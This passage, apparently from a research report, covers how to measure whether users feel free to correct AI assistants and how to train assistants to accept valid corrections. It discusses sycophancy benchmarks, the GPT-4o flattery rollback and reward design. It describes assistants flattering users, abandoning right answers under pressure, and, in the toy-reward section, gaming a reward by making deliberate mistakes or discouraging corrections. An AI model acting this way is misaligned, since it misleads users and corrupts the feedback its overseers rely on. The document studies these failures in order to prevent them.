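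The researchers also fix how many answers are wrong, say four of the twelve. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly assigned people at random to one of five AI assistants and set the accuracy of four of the assistants at 66%, high enough for the advice to be useful but low enough that people wouldn't follow it uncritically. An assistant that misreads a third of receipts may still make participants unusually suspicious. One error in twelve would feel more natural, but the researchers would learn less from each person.

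Planted errors should resemble ones that assistants actually make, such as reporting the subtotal instead of the total. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants rated six correct statements about data and four incorrect ones modelled on common failures of AI analysis. Planted errors can still be too easy to catch. *Jarvis* (2026), which tested an AI that points out factual errors in group conversations, warns that real errors are messier and often hedged. Its participants also made 32 unplanted errors, which the AI handled about as well as the planted ones. An experimenter can make the same comparison by logging any unplanted mistakes the assistant makes.

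Next, the researchers randomly assign each participant to one version of the assistant. One version might just report the amounts, while another adds, "Tell me if a figure doesn't match your receipt." Both make the same errors. This resembles the comparison of encouraging and discouraging surgeons in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, but adds the neutral group that trial lacked. The assistant's manner could have a much smaller effect than the surgeon's. In a simulation by Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, a supervisor told trainee anaesthetists to give blood to a patient who had refused it on religious grounds. Most trainees did not question the order, even when the researchers had made the team non-hierarchical.

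Finally, participants fill in a private form, which the researchers promise not to show the assistant. The form can borrow its wording from *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which asked people whether they had noticed "any incorrect content, flaws or gaps" in a reply and, if so, to describe the problem. The descriptions help separate people who saw the error from people who guessed.

Choosing when to hand out this form is hard. If participants get it after every receipt, they learn to look for errors, and some may feel that they have already reported the problem. If they get it at the end, along with the answers, some will notice an error only when they reread them. The researchers could ask a separate group to mark errors silently as they work, and compare the two counts.

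Researchers can't tell participants about the planted errors beforehand, because a warning would change how carefully they read. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) studied a chatbot that gave people false information. With an ethics board's approval, the researchers didn't disclose this until the debriefing, when they told everyone which statements had been wrong and corrected them. A planted error such as a misread receipt is less likely to mislead anyone afterwards, but participants should still get an explanation.

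### Three rates

The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that users object to, and the false-objection rate is the share of right answers that they object to. The voicing rate is the share of noticed errors that users tell the assistant about. Suppose that users privately mark 60 of 100 planted errors and tell the assistant about 40 of those. The correction rate is 40%, and the voicing rate is:

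40 / 60 = two thirds

If users had noticed only those 40 errors, the correction rate would also have been 40%, but the voicing rate would have been 100%. Those users would need help spotting errors, and making the assistant more approachable would not help them. If the 28% figure from the hospital simulation covers only the dangers that participants recognised, the voicing rate was 28%. If it covers all the dangers, the voicing rate was about 42%.

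The voicing rate can mislead when two groups notice different errors. Suppose a chatty assistant distracts people from all but the most glaring mistakes. If those mistakes are easy to mention, the voicing rate will go up even though nobody feels freer to object. Researchers should therefore report how many errors each group noticed and how many it mentioned, and compare the groups on each planted error separately.

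They also have to decide beforehand what counts as an objection. A count of plain objections would have missed most of the challenges in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, where staff mostly hinted. In the other hospital simulation, 35% of the challenges were graded as oblique, 25% as raising the problem and then dropping it, and 40% as pressing the point. When a user challenges an assistant, "£84?" could count as a hint, and "change it to £48" as an instruction that fixes the error without calling it an error. Graders should not know which version of the assistant the participant had.

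Researchers need to analyze an assistant's right and wrong answers separately. Yazan and colleagues did this and found that people who trusted chatbots more did better on questions the chatbot got right and worse on questions it got wrong. An average over all the questions could have hidden both effects.

### Effort or embarrassment?

Embarrassment may not explain all 20 cases in which users noticed an error but didn't mention it. Some users probably typed the right amount into the claim themselves, much as the hospital staff fixed what they could without speaking. Asking people for their reasons doesn't settle the matter. When the hospital researchers asked participants why they had kept quiet, 37% had no answer and only 12% mentioned the senior physician's authority.

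Changing what objecting involves is more informative. A one-click flag beside each amount removes most of the effort. Sending the report to a different listener, such as a separate checking tool that corrects the claim, takes the same effort but spares the user from contradicting the assistant that made the mistake. Nass used similar logic when he had people rate a computer on a different machine. The invented results below show how many of 100 planted errors users in each group report, given that every group notices 60.

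| How users report an error | To the assistant that made it | To a separate checking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a message | 40 | 45 |
| Clicking a flag | 54 | 56 |

With these results, effort would explain most of the unreported errors. Letting users flag an error instead of typing a message adds 14 reports when they address the assistant, while having them type to a different listener adds only 5. Even with both changes, users leave 4 errors unreported, perhaps because they consider them trivial.

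The flag also saves users from deciding how to word a complaint, so some of its 14 extra reports may come from people who felt awkward about the wording. Changing the listener isolates the social part of users' reluctance better than the flag does, provided participants expect both listeners to fix the error equally well. But it will miss a fear of looking foolish that users feel with any listener. To detect that fear, researchers could tell some participants that a person will read the conversation and others that nobody will.

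### Readier to object, or better at spotting errors?

An assistant that invites correction might raise the correction rate just by getting people to object to right answers as well as wrong ones. Signal detection theory measures separately how well people tell the two apart and how readily they object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems.

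In the theory, every answer arouses some degree of suspicion. Suspicion of right answers varies from one to the next in a bell curve, and suspicion of wrong answers forms a second bell curve that is centred higher. A user objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(correction rate) − z(false-objection rate)

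Here z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.25 for 60% and about −1.64 for 5%. The table applies the formula to the objection rates from the earlier example of an assistant that becomes easier to contradict.

| Wrong answers objected to | Right answers objected to | d′ | Threshold, in standard deviations above the average right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
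| 60% | 5% | 0.25 + 1.64 = about 1.9 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = about 1.7 | 0.84 |

The correction rate rose by 20 points because users became more willing to object. Their threshold for objecting fell by about half, while d′, which measures how well they could tell wrong answers from right ones, fell slightly. If d′ had stayed at 1.9, users who objected to 20% of right answers would have caught about 85% of the wrong ones.

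A lower threshold doesn't prove that users feel less embarrassed, because a flag that saves effort would lower it too. It helps to calculate d′ and the threshold again from the private forms. If both groups mark the same answers in private but one reports more of them to the assistant, the assistant's manner has probably changed what people are willing to say, not what they believe.

The formula assumes that suspicion varies equally for right and wrong answers, as does *Beyond AI advice* (2026) in its analysis of how people accept right and wrong advice from an AI. A mixture of glaring and subtle errors could violate this assumption by making suspicion vary more for wrong answers. The formula also fails when someone objects to every error or never objects to a right answer, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add half to the count and one to the total, as *Socially fluent AI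 decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. Four corrections out of four become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. But with so few errors per person, an individual participant's d′ means little.

### How many people?

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in the correction rate from 40% to 50%, and each participant meets one planted error. The number of people needed in each group is:

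n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² = about 385

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting the rise if it is real. The 55 students in the surgeon trial were enough because its two groups differed by 52 points, which takes only about a dozen people per group to detect.

Planting four errors per person reduces the number of people needed, though not to a quarter, because someone who mentions one error will tend to mention the next. If each person's responses correlate at 0.3, about 183 people per group are enough. Researchers can also analyse only the errors that people noticed. If each person sees one error and 60% notice it, the same rise takes the voicing rate from 67% to 83%, and about 172 people per group would be enough to detect it. This method is safe only if both groups notice the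 same errors.

Combining several questions in one experiment requires many participants. Researchers need four groups of about 770 people each to learn whether a flag adds 10 points more with one manner of assistant than with another.

### What current benchmarks score

Companies more often use benchmarks, which are standard tests that run automatically. Most benchmarks in this area send a model an objection and score its reply. A model could score perfectly even if no real user felt free to contradict it.

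In some benchmarks, researchers write all the objections beforehand. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models on nine scenes of four user messages each. In one scene, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. The benchmark scores whether the model holds its position and how it does so, for instance by naming the user's feelings or giving a warning. Newer models gave in less often. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) repeats the same push for an answer over three turns and varies only what precedes it, such as an appeal to authority or an expression of despair.

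Other benchmarks have a language model play the user, so that each objection responds to what the tested model has just said. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user defends a mistaken belief for up to 25 turns, longer than almost any real user would, and must never concede or soften it. The benchmark scores how often the tested model gives in, how soon, and how firmly it holds its position until then. On false factual beliefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed in 51% of conversations by the fifth turn and 97% by the twenty-fifth. GPT-5.6 Terra's failure rate rose from 25% to 65% over the same turns. These figures include a few questions that the models got wrong at the start.

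*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 shorter conversations and separately scores whether a model keeps to the evidence and whether it acknowledges the user's feelings. Eight models failed on evidence in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's evidence failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A benchmark that scored only sycophancy would have shown only the improvement, but a cold reply might discourage a user from objecting again.

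All these scores depend on how the simulated or scripted user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models the same questions with and without an objection, to subtract changes of answer that would have happened anyway. Among the ten models in the main comparison, the ranking by how often they gave in to a user with the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking by how often they gave in to a user who merely disputed the answer. Wording also matters, since three small models in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) abandoned their answers 13 to 29 points less often, on average, under twelve new wordings than under the original one. The audit *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises benchmarks for treating such choices as fixed. Real users object in many ways, from "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" to "thats wrong", so one script is a poor guide to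 how a model will respond to them.

Some benchmarks also count a justified change of answer as a failure. According to *PARROT* (2025), an earlier benchmark called SycEval reported sycophancy of about 58%, but most of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) scores "selectivity" instead:

selectivity = wrong answers fixed after a right suggestion (%) − right answers dropped after a wrong suggestion (%)

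An assistant can be scored by taking the percentage of wrong answers it fixes when corrected and subtracting the percentage of right answers it drops when a user wrongly objects. This resembles comparing how often users correct wrong answers with how often they object to right ones. Both percentages are still needed, because a model that fixes 90% and drops 50% gets the same score as one that fixes 50% and drops 10%. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), one model accepted 98% of valid corrections to its medical answers, but it passed only 36% of a combined test that also required it to keep right answers when someone pressed it without evidence.

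*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of support for users' agency, comes closer to measuring whether people can object. It tests whether models ask clarifying questions, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning, keep social boundaries and avoid steering the user's values. Each behaviour has 500 single-message tests, and a language model deducts points for faults in the reply. The 25 models tested averaged 24% for clarifying questions and 40% for correcting misinformation. Clarifying questions can prevent some errors, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model helps a user say that the assistant is wrong.

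### Can simulated users replace people?

Language models already play the user in benchmarks, but simulated users could replace the 385 people per group only if they hesitated, softened their objections and gave up as real people do.

Simulated users soften their language too much. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service problems to the same AI agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and expressed uncertainty twice as often (14.6% compared with 7.3%). Real customers were more likely to say something like "This is ridiculous", while simulators tended to try another approach. Most general-purpose simulators also made the agent look better than it was. The agent solved 63.6% of problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.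 The language measures rely on word lists and cover whole conversations, so they don't isolate reactions to errors. GPT-4o is an old model, but more capable models were not reliably more like people.

Simulators also object at the wrong moments. Real users push back more after the assistant disagrees with them than after it agrees, but a simulator that Huang based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. The simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It objected 16% of the time when the assistant agreed with a user's correct claim and 58% of the time when the assistant agreed with an incorrect one.

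In one such conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulator meant to play that user explained why it was mistaken. A simulated participant like this would probably catch far more planted errors than people do.

Two simulators based on Claude models responded to disagreement more like people, but they pushed back after 43% and 50% of disagreements, compared with about 21% for people. Showing the GPT simulator examples of real replies made it push back somewhat less overall, but it did not push back more often after a disagreement than after agreement.

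Simulated users give up less often than real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with the customers in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed up the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. They showed half as much resistance as the real customers who ended up not buying. A company that tests its assistant on simulated users might never find out that the assistant's replies to objections drive people away.

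Part of the difficulty may be that language models learn from what people write, and a user who notices an error but keeps quiet leaves no text to learn from. A simulator could fill in the private form, but its answers would not be evidence that it had held back a doubt out of embarrassment.

Simulated users are still useful for rehearsing a study. They can reveal that a planted error never appears, or that the assistant corrects it before the user can object. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. They also advise improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and testing it on another.

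## How could an assistant be trained to welcome correction?

Before a company can train an assistant to welcome correction, it has to decide how the assistant should behave when it and a user disagree. Several companies now publish long documents on how their models should behave. These give fairly clear guidance on how an assistant should disagree with a user, but less on how it can make disagreement easy for the user.

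### What developers ask for

Anthropic sets an unusually strict standard of honesty in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Claude should not give vague answers to placate people or tell even the white lies that many consider polite, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. It should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". This rules out the lip service that Goffman thought kept conversations running smoothly. Claude should still let users make the decisions that are theirs to make. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

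Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), how the assistant should respond depends on the kind of question. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, it should follow the evidence. On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should respect the user's preference. On most moral questions, it should set out the main views without taking a side. It may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not try to persuade the user to give the theory up. An earlier version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), permitted disagreement but did not require it, saying that the assistant "may politely push back" instead of agreeing to everything.

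Microsoft's newer document, still a draft, has 37 pages on keeping humans in control and is meant to guide the company's models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars those models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). These rules protect people's power to stop or change a model, which is different from getting it to accept a user's correction of a factual error. An assistant could accept every shutdown and still wrongly insist that 14 March 2026 is a Friday. Askell and colleagues similarly write that supporting human oversight doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say.

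Anthropic comes closest to asking for an assistant that is easy to contradict. Askell and colleagues want Claude to admit uncertainty, avoid sounding more confident than it is, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. An assistant could do all three without ever asking a user to check a detail such as a date.

### Aims and behaviour

None of these documents is evidence of how a model behaves. Askell and colleagues warn that training is difficult and that Claude may not always match their description. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it.

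A model can often side with users even when its maker officially discourages sycophancy, as OpenAI does. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini questions with two possible answers, along with a user's opinion. Across three sets of questions, it chose the answer that matched the user's opinion between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time. A model that ignored the opinion would have matched it about half the time. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and most of these questions have no agreed answer, but the model had no instructions to be agreeable.

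### Learning from ratings

Part of the explanation is that companies train assistants on what people like. In the standard method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, *r*. The chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is then:

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The company next uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the assistant to produce replies that score highly. It usually adds a penalty for straying too far from how the assistant wrote before this step.

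This can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose that raters choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that politely disagrees 60% of the time. The difference in score is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. If the penalty has a strength of 0.1, a common setting, training ideally multiplies the assistant's odds of agreeing by:

e^(0.405 / 0.1) = about 58

An assistant that used to agree half the time would then agree about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it also makes the assistant agree more often.

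Ratings also miss objections that users never voice. A user who finds one wrong amount among twelve receipts might fix it by hand and still give the assistant a thumbs-up because the other eleven were right. The company then doesn't learn that the assistant made an error or that the user didn't mention it. Hired raters who compare single replies have a similar problem, because they never find out which reply would have led the user to speak up next.

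### Why agreement gets good ratings

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Other Reddit users had judged the writers of 2,000 Reddit posts to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of those writers that they weren't at fault.

In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its replies about 9% higher for quality. Cheng and colleagues point out that such ratings give developers little reason to reduce sycophancy, and that training on them can increase it.

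People may want comfort when they talk about a quarrel and accuracy when they ask for the date of an event, so these results might not carry over to factual corrections. The study also shows why a company can't eliminate sycophancy just by rewarding disagreement. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", a model can flatter the user by disagreeing.

Naveed and Fain tested more directly whether people like an assistant that keeps its position when challenged. They wrote instructions for three versions of GPT-5.4-mini and gave a fourth, the baseline, none. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and change its answer only for new evidence or a valid reason. The "soft" version was supportive and criticised gently. The "hard" version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

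In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a different answer, often a wrong one. In a separate study, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as a four-day working week.

| Version | Accuracy after repeated pressure | What participants thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than every other version, and less trustworthy than the baseline |
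| Baseline | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Soft | 44.7% | No significant difference from the baseline |
| Hard | 8.7% | No significant difference from the baseline |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the instructions mainly changed how the model responded to a challenge rather than what it knew. The pressure test gives less evidence about whether the objective version would accept a valid correction, because a model that ignored every objection would do well on it.

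The ratings were 0.5 to 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale, which is enough to worry a company that compares versions by user satisfaction. But participants rated policy discussions, in which the assistant had no wrong answers to resist, so the study doesn't show that people prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The instructions also didn't vary tone separately from agreement, so participants may have disliked either being contradicted or the way the objective version did it.

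In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used. People who got objective feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline. The emails were fairly easy to write, which may have hidden a benefit from franker feedback.

More flattery didn't raise ratings above the baseline either. In an earlier experiment, people trusted a chatbot less when it both praised them and changed its position to match theirs. A company that trains on ratings may therefore gain little by making an already agreeable assistant more agreeable, but it could still lose approval by making it less so.

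### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure of this kind came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. Peters, in *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’*, quotes the company's description of the updated model's personality as "overly flattering or agreeable". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

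OpenAI had made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt it was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of its tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. The company had rewarded other behaviour, even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

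### Training for warmth

Training an assistant to be kind, in the hope that users will feel more comfortable objecting, can make it less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five models to write warmer replies. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests, so a company could easily miss the problem.

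Models trained in the same way to be colder lost less reliability, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The warm models may have learned from human writing that people who comfort each other tend not to correct each other. A trainer who wants warmth without sycophancy could include examples in which the assistant kindly corrects a user who is wrong.

### Learning from examples of objections

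The most direct method is to show a model the same objection in two situations, one where the user is right and one where they are mistaken, with a good and a bad reply to each. Training then makes the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely.

| Situation | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrote "Friday", and the user says the 14th is a Saturday | Checks, changes the day and says so | Apologises and writes "Friday" again |
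| The assistant wrote "Saturday", and the user says the 14th is a Friday | Checks, keeps "Saturday" and gives a reason | Apologises and writes "Friday" |

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal tried something close to this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They had language models argue with each other and used the arguments to create training examples, some in which a model should change its answer and some in which it should not. Models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good arguments, and models trained only to accept it became worse at resisting bad ones. Training on both gave the best overall results. The experiment didn't include human users, so it doesn't show whether they would feel free to contradict such an assistant.

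Other researchers have concentrated on training models to resist challenges. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen and colleagues (2024) located the parts of a model that most affected its sycophancy, less than 5% of the total, and retrained only those, because retraining the whole model can damage its other abilities.

Training examples can also teach the wrong lesson. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues trained models on claims whose truth was independent of the user's stated opinion. They left out claims that the model couldn't already judge, since a model can't learn to follow the truth over the user's opinion if it doesn't know what is true. For the same reason, an assistant being trained to handle objections about dates should have a calendar to check.

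### Written rules and character

Human raters are slow and expensive, so companies also use models to rate replies. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies according to written principles, then had a model use such principles to choose between pairs of replies. The researchers wanted to make the assistant less harmful, not easier to contradict. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its current constitution to produce training examples and to rank replies.

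A trainer could use a rule such as "Prefer the reply that changes its answer only when the user is right, and that says exactly what it changed." A model can judge millions of conversations by this rule, and the trainer can give it the right answers, which human raters often lack. Without those answers, the judging model may be as easy to sway as the assistant. In one earlier comparison, GPT-4o mini sided with a challenger more often when judging a conversation than when taking part in one.

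Character training aims at broader traits. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes Anthropic's version. The model writes messages that call for a trait such as open-mindedness and answers each in several ways. It then ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait and learns from the rankings. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude now also uses the constitution to create many kinds of training data.

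Askell and colleagues give a reason to prefer traits to narrow rules. They worry that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule such as "always thank users for corrections" could similarly produce an assistant that thanks users without fixing its mistakes. A trait such as caring more about getting the answer right than about having been right might carry over better to new situations, but it is harder to test. A non-exhaustive search found no published results on whether character training makes users readier to object.

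### Practising whole conversations

All of these methods can work on one reply at a time, but an invitation to correct something helps only later, if the user responds. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores a reply by the conversation that follows it. The model being trained writes a possible reply, and another language model plays the user for a few more turns. The trainers then score the first reply by how well the task turned out and how efficient and engaging the conversation was. A question can therefore score higher than a confident guess, even though it takes up a turn.

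The simulated user has a goal that the assistant has to find out, much as the assistant pricing the school trip had to learn from the parent that only 40 children were going.

CollabLLM did 18.5% better on tasks than the models Wu and colleagues compared it with, and language-model judges rated it 46.3% better for interactivity. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The results are encouraging, partly because people liked an assistant that asked more of them. But the tasks were about working out what users wanted, and the study didn't measure whether users told the assistant about its mistakes.

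*SWEET-RL* (2025) applies a related approach to programming and web design. During training, a second model with access to information hidden from the assistant, such as a finished solution, evaluates each of the assistant's turns. This raised success rates by about six percentage points over other methods of training on whole conversations. The same approach could help with correction, because a model shown where the mistake is can assess whether the assistant's question was likely to reveal it.

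Simulated users object more readily than real ones, which could spoil the training. If a simulated parent always mentions the 40 children unprompted, the assistant can do well in training without learning to ask. Trainers would have to make some simulated users keep quiet unless the assistant invites correction, and use studies of real people to decide how often simulated users should do this.

### A toy reward

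Suppose a trainer uses simulated users who sometimes hold back, and knows the right answer to every question. A simple reward for each conversation could be:

reward = 1 for a right final answer − 0.5 for dropping a right answer − 0.02 for each invitation to correct

The penalty makes the assistant score lower for abandoning a right answer than for never giving one. The small deduction for inviting correction accounts for the time users spend reading the invitations.

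To see when an invitation is worth the charge, take the earlier example in which easier objecting raised users' objections from 60% to 80% of wrong answers and from 5% to 20% of right ones. Suppose an invitation has that effect and the assistant judges 95% of objections correctly. If an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, inviting correction changes the expected reward by:

0.20 × 0.95 × p − 0.15 × 0.05 × 1.5 × (1 − p) − 0.02

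The first term is the gain from fixing more errors. The second is the loss from dropping more right answers, each of which subtracts 1.5 (the lost credit plus the penalty). The total is positive when *p* is above about 16%, so the assistant should learn to invite correction only on its less certain answers. With a charge of 0.05, the threshold would be about 30%. With no charge, it would be about 6%, and the assistant would invite correction on many answers that hardly needed it.

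#### Paying for objections

The trainer could instead reward the assistant whenever a user objects, which may seem simpler because the trainer wants to see objections. The next table shows the rewards with a bonus of 0.5 added for each objection.

| What happens | Toy reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer is right and the user says nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The first answer is wrong, the user objects and the assistant fixes it | 1 | 1.5 |
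| The first answer is wrong and the user says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The first answer is right, the user objects and the assistant keeps it | 1 | 1.5 |
| The first answer is right, the user objects and the assistant drops it | −0.5 | 0 |

With the bonus, the assistant gets more reward for making a mistake and fixing it than for being right the first time. If 5% of users object to a right answer and the assistant keeps it, a right answer gets an average reward of 1.025. A deliberate mistake gets more if at least 69% of users point it out. The assistant would therefore get the most reward by making mistakes that users can't miss, such as dating an invitation 31 February.

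The assistant could also draw out objections by stating correct answers in a doubtful or provocative way, or by asking "Are you sure you agree?" until the user found something to dispute. Rewarding only objections that turn out to be right would stop this, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from making deliberate mistakes.

Penalizing the assistant for each correction would be just as bad. It would score higher when users kept quiet about its errors, so it might learn to discourage corrections by sounding certain or hurt. To reduce mistakes in first answers, a trainer can grade those answers directly, whether or not the user notices an error. To teach the assistant to handle corrections, the trainer can write a mistake into the conversation and reward the assistant only for what it does afterwards, so that it gets no credit for making the mistake.

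#### Mixing right and wrong objections

Training also has to include enough objections of both kinds. The table below gives the average toy reward per objection for three ways of responding, excluding invitations. "Checks" means the assistant judges 80% of objections correctly.

| Objections in training | Always gives in | Never changes its answer | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
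| Half right, half wrong | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| All wrong | −0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |

The assistant gets the most reward by giving in without checking if users in training are always right, and by ignoring them if they are always wrong. The second case is a risk for any company that trains only against sycophancy. With these figures, checking gets the most reward when between about 27% and 86% of the objections are right. An assistant that checks less accurately needs a more even mixture of right and wrong objections, or it will learn either to give in or to ignore users without checking.

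The wording has to vary too. If the simulated users who are right always give reasons and the mistaken ones always shout, the assistant can score well by judging how they phrase their objections, without checking whether they are right. Both groups should include people who hint, apologise, or just type "thats wrong".

Human ratings could still help with tone. A trainer could first discard every reply that gets the facts wrong or handles the objection badly, then ask people which of the remaining replies they prefer. Raters could then steer the assistant away from coldness without rewarding false agreement. If participants marked down the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini because of how it disagreed, this method might recover much of their approval. If they disliked disagreement itself, a company would have to accept lower ratings for an assistant that kept its correct answers.
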